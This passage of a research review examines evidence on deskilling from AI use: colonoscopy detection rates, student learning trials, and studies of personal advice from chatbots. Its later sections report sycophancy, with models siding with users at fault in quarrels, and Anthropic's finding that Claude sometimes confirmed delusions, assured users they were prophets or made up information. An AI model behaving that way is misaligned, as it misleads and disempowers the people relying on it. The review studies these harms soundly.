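On days with the software on, doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That is also below the rate before the software arrived, although this smaller fall could be chance. Software that marks growths should have raised the rate. Lower rates on both kinds of day could mean that doctors were busier, that patients were healthier, or that doctors had begun to search less carefully whether or not the software was on.

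A few doctors account for much of the fall. The five women's unaided rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by ones closer to average.

Even if the software caused the fall, lack of practice is a doubtful explanation. The doctors did 795 unaided colonoscopies in the first period and 648 in the second, so they had hardly stopped practising. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a loss of effort, which a doctor could reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

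In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation, skill reallocation. They suggest that when a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and attend more to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same in the Polish study, but these are too rare for this to be strong evidence either way. Replying to the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

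### Attempts to find the effect elsewhere

Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years.

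| Study | Doctors | When they worked unaided | What they had to find | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On days between AI use | An adenoma or cancer | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the AI was removed | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After the AI was removed | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
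| Okumura and colleagues | 53, excluding novices | In rooms without AI | An adenoma | No decline over three years |

Neither change in the Norwegian trial was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because they tested doctors after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But they did not test anyone unaided during the AI phase, so their result is equally consistent with a temporary loss and with no loss. Their measure also leaves out growths smaller than 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in finding those.

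The Japanese study more closely matches the Polish one because doctors worked with and without AI during the same period. Doctors who started with high detection rates even kept improving without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study covered only one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reaches a less reassuring conclusion from the same Japanese data. Without AI, doctors found more large adenomas and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds any adenoma is a poor measure of how well doctors find the growths that matter most to patients.

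On this evidence, a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors who use AI part of the time looks unlikely. A temporary drop is possible, but only the Polish study supports it, and the extra workload might explain its result.

### Are basic abilities safer than skills?

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills are learned ways of doing particular tasks, such as arithmetic or flying. Basic abilities are general capacities that support many skills, such as selective attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). By this definition, the pilots' navigation is a skill, even though it is mental.

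Cash and colleagues expect skills to decay when people hand the relevant work entirely to AI, but they think basic abilities may be more resilient. Their main argument draws on cognitive training research, in which people who practise memory or attention exercises get better at those exercises but improve little at anything else. This suggests that basic abilities are hard to change, so they may also decline little without practice.

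The last step is the weakest, because a training course adds a few hours of mental effort to a life that already contains plenty, while AI might remove much of that effort for years. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that research links schooling, which also lasts for years, to modest changes in basic abilities. They leave open whether relying on AI for decades, or from early childhood, could have a similar effect.

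A long randomised trial could refute the claim. Researchers would assign some people to do much of their mental work with AI for a year or more and others to do it without. They would then test everyone's attention and working memory on tasks unlike any the AI group had handed over. A lasting fall in that group's scores across several tests would count strongly against resilience. The researchers would have to choose the tests in advance, because otherwise a defender of the claim could say that whatever declined was only a skill.

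Spatial memory is a borderline case, since people use it for much more than driving. If GPS use had clearly caused the Montreal drivers to get worse at mazes, the harm would have extended beyond the task they handed over, which would somewhat weaken the claim. But the evidence that GPS use caused the decline is too weak to show this. The 13 drivers who returned also showed no change over three years on general tests of memory and non-verbal reasoning, which slightly favours resilience.

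The claim about skills would also be false if people who had completely handed over a task for years still did it as well as those who had kept practising. The Norwegian and Japanese results don't show this, because the doctors were still inspecting the bowel themselves.

### Getting a skill back

Psychologists can measure how much of a skill survives by timing how long a person takes to relearn it. If a navigator took 40 hours to learn a procedure and takes only 10 to relearn it, she has saved 75% of the original time, even if she failed completely when she first tried it again. Whether that first attempt or the relearning time matters more depends on the situation. A pilot whose instruments fail has only the first attempt, while an accounting firm that loses its software can give its staff a few weeks to relearn the work.

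Many studies don't separate retention from relearning. People often improve during the test, so an average over many attempts will understate how much they had lost. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to measure the two separately for this reason. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people keep after a period of disuse. None of the studies of pilots, drivers and doctors described above retrained people who had lost a skill and tracked their recovery.

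More is known about preventing the loss. Aviation rules already require recent practice. Casner and colleagues report that the rules let pilots fly by sight without passengers after a break of almost two years, but by instruments only after a break of six months or less. They recommend that pilots practice navigation and fault diagnosis more often, possibly in computer-based simulators. The practice may have to be varied, because pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings handled the simulated failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

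Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors have scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off. But the Polish doctors already had regular days without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If the software was the cause, unaided practice alone did not prevent the loss. Doctors might also need feedback on what they miss, or a reason to search as carefully as they did before. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

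## Skills and persistence that never form

The pilots and doctors in those studies had learned their work before they began using machines to help with it. Someone who has that help from the first day risks never-skilling, which means not learning the work at all, and she may not realise that anything is missing.

### Why effort that feels inefficient can teach

To solve (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, a student has to see that she cannot add thirds to quarters directly, convert both to twelfths, add them to get 11/12, then multiply and simplify to get 11/20. She may have to search her memory for a rule, or try a wrong one and work out why it fails. If a chatbot gives her the answer in seconds, her worksheet will look just as good, but she won't have practised any of these steps.

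Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, which is what people can still do later. The memory researchers Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but improve learning. Trying to recall a fact before looking it up is one example.

Learners often prefer the easier method even when it teaches them less. In a trial in England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered the texts better than those who used only a chatbot. The pupils still preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. The trial is one of 52 causal studies in the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University.

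Effort is only useful if it exercises the skill a person is trying to learn. Someone studying statistics gains little from doing long division by hand. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) notes that handing over mental work can give students more room to explore ideas. Struggling can also be less useful than a good explanation. In another trial that Walker and colleagues reviewed, 199 US college students got feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Those who immediately received the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints.

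### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied ability and persistence (the willingness to keep trying when a problem is hard). They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three randomised experiments. In each, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems while a control group worked without AI. After about ten minutes, the experimenters removed GPT-5 and everyone tried three more problems. Participants knew that GPT-5 would be unavailable for some problems, but not when it would be removed.

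Getting help took almost no effort. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 had each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants could also skip problems, and their pay did not depend on how many they answered correctly.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, AI group | Solved unaided, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
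|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has the largest gap and the weakest design. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 25% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept many weak participants of the kind excluded from the control group.

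This flaw could account for most of the gap. If the AI group started with the same share of weak participants, about 42 of the 185 people who remained in it would have failed without GPT-5's help. If those 42 could solve only 10% of the final problems and the rest did as well as the control group, the AI group would have averaged about 59% even if using GPT-5 had done no harm. That is close to the 57% it scored.

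The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before anyone had access to GPT-5. Liu and colleagues excluded people who got none of them right, which removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the control group a side panel of worked examples that disappeared when GPT-5 did, in case the change of screen was distracting. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71% against 77% (effect size −0.19), but it is still unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was about the same among people who had solved all three easy problems.

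In the second experiment, the AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group skipped 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so skipping accounts for about half of the six-point gap in solve rates. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 79% and the control group about 83%.

The clearest evidence of reduced persistence therefore comes from the reading experiment, where the difference in skipping was significant and the groups were better matched than in the first experiment. But that difference rests on a small number of skipped problems. Each person had three final problems, and the 85 people in the AI group skipped roughly 20 in total, while the 83 in the control group skipped two or three.

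At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used GPT-5. The 189 people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 82 who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This doesn't show that asking for hints caused the higher score, because participants chose how to use GPT-5, and those who asked for hints may have cared more about the task.

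Such differences seem to have been large. The 37 people who never used GPT-5 solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, which also worked without AI. People who turn down help are probably better at fractions or more determined. The answer-seekers and hint-seekers had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it was a rough measure of ability and an even rougher measure of determination.

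Two processes could explain why the AI group did worse. The control group got more practice. It also had more chances to learn from errors, because participants saw the correct solution after each mistake. Missing that practice is never-skilling on a small scale, although most of these adults had presumably been taught fractions at school. The AI group may instead have been less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working unaided feels harder by comparison, and that people who never work alone do not find out what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either suggestion.

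Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing GPT-5, so they don't know how long the effect lasts. Their participants also lost no money by skipping a problem. Shaw and Nave found that combining payment for correct answers with feedback made people more careful about a chatbot's advice, and a student with an exam to pass might also try harder than a participant paid a fixed fee.

### School mathematics and programming

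*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Türkiye, who had four 90-minute sessions of mathematics practice over a semester. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot. A second used GPT Tutor, which gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers. Both tools ran on GPT-4. A third group had no AI.

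Bastani and colleagues found that students with GPT Base did better during practice, but after losing access to it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A drop of that size would lower an average mark of 60 to about 50. They suggest that students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch". GPT Tutor, which withheld answers and offered better hints, largely prevented the loss, but it is unclear which feature was responsible.

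Something similar may be happening outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), one of the studies that Walker and colleagues reviewed, analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that use graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when working unsupervised.

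On supervised tests, the odds of solving the text problems fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had an 80% chance of solving a text problem would now have a 75% chance. Comparing the two kinds of problem rules out causes that affected both equally, such as a general decline in mathematics, but it does not show which students had used a chatbot.

Never-skilling can also affect people learning at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which software developers learned an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. The developers with AI understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it. They were not significantly faster on average. Those who delegated the coding completely saved some time but learned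 less about the library.

Developers need to read code and find errors to check what an AI has written. A beginner who never learns these skills is therefore poorly equipped to supervise the assistant that did the work for her, much like Bainbridge's operators. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways developers worked with the AI, and in three of them the developers stayed mentally engaged and still learned well. As with Liu and colleagues' hint-seekers, this better learning may partly reflect which developers chose to work that way.

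### A trial in which students learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay on it. A random half of the students could use AI, and about two-thirds of those did. Everyone then took a test without AI. About a week later, 204 of them returned for another test and another essay, both without AI.

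Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3% on the first test, and 5.1 points above its average of 49.5% on the second test a week later. The effect size was about 0.27 on both tests. These figures include students who were allowed to use AI but did not, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger. Students with access to AI also broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to about a third of their gain on that test.

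The results for writing are less clear. Essays that students wrote with access to AI were not significantly better than essays written without it. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, students who had previously had AI got higher marks for style and relevance to the question. They also scored higher on accuracy, evidence, organisation and overall quality, but those differences could be due to chance.

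Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs to see how students had used AI. About a third of users had it do the work for them, for example by drafting the essay. These students wrote much better essays than students without AI in the first session (effect size 0.54), but the advantage had vanished a week later (0.02). They did no worse on the later knowledge test than students who had never had AI, but only about two dozen students used AI this way, so the trial could easily have missed a small loss. About half of users had AI help them understand the material, and their advantage on the later test was larger, though it narrowly missed statistical significance.

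### What students do with the time they save

The Middlebury trial more or less fixed how long students studied. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. In ordinary coursework, the students with AI could have finished early and done something else. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes say their findings do not imply that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

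In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), another trial that Walker and colleagues reviewed, Barcaui had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation about AI, either with ChatGPT or with traditional materials. Students with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on the presentation, and the others 5.8 hours. In a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had used traditional materials understood the subject better. Their extra 2.6 hours of study might explain the whole difference, but that would still be an effect of having ChatGPT, since saving time is one of the main reasons students use it.

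The two trials can be consistent with each other. At Middlebury, students without AI improved by about 26 percentage points, and access to AI added another 6.7 points, so students with AI learned roughly 26% more in the same time. Barcaui's ChatGPT users spent 45% less time than students without it. If both figures applied to one student, and learning were proportional to time, she would learn about 0.7 times as much as without AI (1.26 × 0.55). To learn the same amount as without AI, she would have to learn 1.8 times as much per hour.

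This is only an illustration. The tasks were different, and people often learn more in the first hour of study than in the last, which would lower the break-even point. But a tool can make each hour of study more productive and still leave a student knowing less.

### Correcting beliefs without teaching people to judge

A chatbot can also give someone the right answer without teaching them to find it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Participants first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and finally judged new items alone. They repeated this two and four weeks later, and 67 of the original 105 people completed the study and passed its attention checks.

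Discussing a news item with the chatbot raised participants' accuracy on that item by about 21 percentage points on average, but they did not get better at judging news on their own. They were 6.8 points less accurate at the start of the last session, before using the chatbot again, than at the start of the first, though this drop could be due to chance. On new items judged right after the discussions, accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first and last sessions, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes. Over the month, 18 of the 67 participants became more confident that the AI was teaching them.

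The study had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused the decline. People may have grown tired of the task or put in less effort. The lack of improvement is easier to interpret, although discussing a dozen items in a month is little training. Accuracy fell much less at the start of sessions than at the end, which suggests that part of the decline was temporary. The effects Liu and colleagues measured within minutes of removing GPT-5 may also be partly temporary.

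### Why the results conflict

Averaged over many experiments, AI has helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments that tested people unaided, and put the average effect at +0.18. The results ranged from losses, such as −0.19 for GPT Base, to clear gains, such as +0.34 for an AI tutor grounded in the course text. Many of these experiments used systems built to teach, so the average is a poor guide to how an ordinary chatbot affects a student's learning.

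Walker and colleagues started with 1,686 papers and found 52 with strong causal evidence, 42 of them about tools for students. They do not average the results, but they conclude that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, and that neither use consistently improves learning. Most of the research on students comes from universities, and none of it establishes whether gains last long term. The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin, which are not among the 52 studies, add to the evidence of harm.

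The evidence has become more favourable during 2026. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist Deming (2026) wrote that in January he could find only a few good studies, which clearly showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75 and had "some cause for optimism". But the newer studies conflict with one another. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study that found hints of benefits for struggling middle school students who practised mathematics with AI, and another in which an AI assistant hurt college students' grades.

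Much of the conflict may come from differences in what people were learning. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 could do exactly what the final test required, so using it replaced the relevant practice. At Middlebury, AI could write the essay, but the tests asked about facts and concepts that students could pick up from its explanations. Walker and colleagues also reviewed a trial with university students learning to program in Python, which suggests that both effects can occur at once. Students with a chatbot covered more topics but understood them less well, and on average they learned about as much as students without one.

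The studies also gave participants different incentives. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, which gave them a reason to learn, while Liu and colleagues' participants were better off finishing quickly.

An immediate test can make a brief drop in effort look like a failure to learn, but longer delays have not produced consistent results either. Barcaui found a loss after 45 days, while Contractor and Reyes found a gain after a week. Contractor and Reyes also cite two earlier experiments with gains of 0.41, one in writing cover letters a day later and the other in modifying code a week later.

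The most popular explanation is that people learn when they ask AI to explain things but not when they ask it for answers. This fits the chat logs from Middlebury, the patterns that Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin observed, and *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a study of Chinese secondary schools that Contractor and Reyes cite. In that study, AI raised homework scores but lowered exam performance, mostly among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it. But people in all of these studies chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

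A better test would randomly assign people to different ways of using AI, but the few trials that did this had conflicting results. Bastani and colleagues found that withholding answers and giving teachers' hints protected students, while the trial of GPT-5 feedback found that immediate answers with explanations worked better than hints. In a third trial, 97 graduate students in data science practised writing hints about errors in code. Some could see the AI's hints only after writing their own, some could see them at any time, and some had no AI. All three groups did about equally well on a later test. Trying first might matter more for beginners, who have less knowledge to draw on than graduate students.

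## Personal judgement and the skill of dealing with other people

People now ask chatbots many personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner or apologise to a brother. Judgement on these questions is harder to test than the ability to add fractions, because they often have no clear right answer. Consulting chatbots might lead people to make worse decisions, or it might weaken their ability to decide for themselves. These harms need different evidence, because even someone with excellent judgement can make a bad decision after one misleading conversation.

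### Situational disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Values here are lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a local forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts but come to feel, after talking to the chatbot, that economic needs outweigh the forest, when that isn't what she cares about most. Or she might know the facts and what she values but, short of time, ask the chatbot to write her public comment, and the comment might not express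 her position.

If she submits that comment, she has acted against her values but lost no ability, since she could still write a better one herself. The definition concerns what happens to a person in a particular situation. This differs from erosion, which is a lasting loss, and from gradual disempowerment, in which people in general lose influence as AI takes over roles in the economy and culture.

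People can also lose a skill without becoming disempowered. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but, with GPS, still knows where she is and can go where she wants. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Noticing that a friend is upset is probably such a skill, so losing social skills could be more serious than losing the ability to steer by the stars.

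Asking for guidance isn't disempowering in itself. Children defer to parents and patients to doctors, often with good results. The hardest cases to judge are about values. A friend with a good argument might also persuade the woman to put jobs before the forest, and most people would say that she had simply changed her mind. Sharma and colleagues judge the change by whether her new view fits her deeper values, but someone reading the conversation usually can't tell.

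### Rating 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, with two outside researchers. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only AI-generated ratings and summaries of the conversations.

One model first discarded conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones, and those where users showed malicious intent. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. Transcripts rarely show what users truly value or what they do next, so the ratings measure disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to harm. Even a good doctor has disempowerment potential in this sense, because she controls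 her patient's access to medicines and much of what he understands about his health.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for each level:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
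| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

Rates this low are very sensitive to mistakes by the rating model. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 1-in-1,300 figure. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

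The differences between topics are more trustworthy because they are larger. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%). The rate was about 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. Potential was also higher when users seemed vulnerable, for example because they were in an acute crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

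In most of these conversations, users invited the distortion by asking questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and they usually accepted the answer. When a conversation could distort beliefs, the most common reason was that Claude had endorsed something the user already believed. Much less often, Claude had made something up. In some of the severe cases, Claude assured users that they were prophets or that conspirators were following them.

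### The rise over time and users' approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The cause of the sharp rise is uncertain. Anthropic released new Claude models at about the same time, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping. Users discussed risky topics more often, but the rate also rose within those topics, so this can't be the whole explanation. People may also have become more comfortable confiding in a chatbot.

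Another possibility is that people now rate different kinds of conversations. Suppose 100 people each rate a conversation one month, 40 to complain about a failed task and 5 after a troubling personal exchange. If better models cut the complaints to 10, the troubling exchanges rise from 5% of the ratings to about 7% (5 of 70), even though their number hasn't changed.

Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average. This may mean people like some conversations that are bad for them. But many of these users got the verdict or script they had asked for, so they had reason to be pleased and may not have been harmed.

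When the transcript contained signs of actual harm, users who seemed to have acted against their values gave fewer thumbs up than average, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify them. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average. People don't know which of their beliefs are false, so their approval is weak evidence of whether a chatbot has misled them.

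Companies train chatbots on human feedback, which could teach the chatbots to disempower people. Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and helps guide training. They had it score answers to 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. Training with such a model might therefore not make the problem much worse, but it would not fix it either.

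### Messages that a chatbot wrote

When users handed over their actions, they most often asked for complete scripts, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users asked what to say, apparently sent the text with little or no change, and came back for the next message.

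According to the AI-written summary of this group, the users did not learn to communicate independently. This is a guess, because Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and did not test anyone's ability. Some of these users may have written such messages badly before they had a chatbot, and some may write well to everyone else they know. Never-skilling is still plausible, because someone who copies every message misses the practice of writing it, much as Liu and colleagues' participants missed practice with fractions when they copied GPT-5's answers.

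Sharma and colleagues found limited evidence of actual harm. About one conversation in 2,100 contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about one in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. They found no signs of actual harm involving value judgements. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent AI-drafted messages to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, saying things such as "it wasn't me", and some damaged the relationship.

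These figures probably miss many cases, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether Claude's drafts led to more regret than the users' own words would have.

### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to different kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and followed up with them afterwards. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

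Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer. That could affect both groups, so the 16-point difference is more informative than the 75.6%.

People can follow advice and still use their own judgement. Participants who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report doing so, and some may have already planned to do what the chatbot advised before the conversation began. The trial had no group advised by a friend or a professional, so it can't show whether people defer more to a chatbot than to a person.

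More than 60% of participants followed advice even when an AI rater classed it as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. Their results are a little more mixed, because people followed advice least often on the most severe problems (62%) and most often on problems of moderate severity. Participants chose which problems to discuss, so these are correlations.

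The advice was also mostly sound. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. Acting on good advice about an important problem is sensible. It would be more worrying if people followed bad advice just as readily, but they seem to notice some flaws. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

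Giving GPT-4o personal details about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The details were limited to demographic information and questionnaire answers. Luettgau and colleagues suggest the effect could be larger for commercial chatbots that remember dozens or hundreds of conversations.

The advice made no lasting difference to how people felt. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

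### Flattery and quarrels

A filter for harmful advice may not catch a chatbot that agrees with users too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models for this sycophancy on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

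Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in such a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised how they had behaved.

| Experiment | How far people felt in the right, after flattery compared with criticism | Willingness to repair the conflict, after flattery compared with criticism |
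|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply friendly or machine-like | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these percentages correspond to about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. After criticism, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after flattery.

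People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated flattering replies higher and were more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. Sharma and colleagues found similarly high approval.

The main weakness is that both kinds of reply took a side, with no neutral reply for comparison. Some of the gap may have come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took attempts at neutrality as agreement. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who became more convinced they were right may have been correct.

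Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, using a second AI step to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, they did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with the flattering chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. This fits the idea that criticism produced part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, but doesn't prove it because the two teams measured different things.

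Flattery did affect how people felt about talking to others. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots and then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (effect size 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26).

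In a study with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Some used a flattering chatbot and others a neutral one. The conversations covered topics where easy agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship. People with the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral chatbot (effect size −0.20). They spent just as much time with other people and were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong.

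The difference in satisfaction is small, and it compares one chatbot with another, not with having no chatbot. Satisfaction is also not a measure of social skill. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who talk to others less often or less deeply might get worse at seeing things from another person's perspective, but they did not observe this.

When 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that its advice was the most useful.

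### Practising conversation with a chatbot

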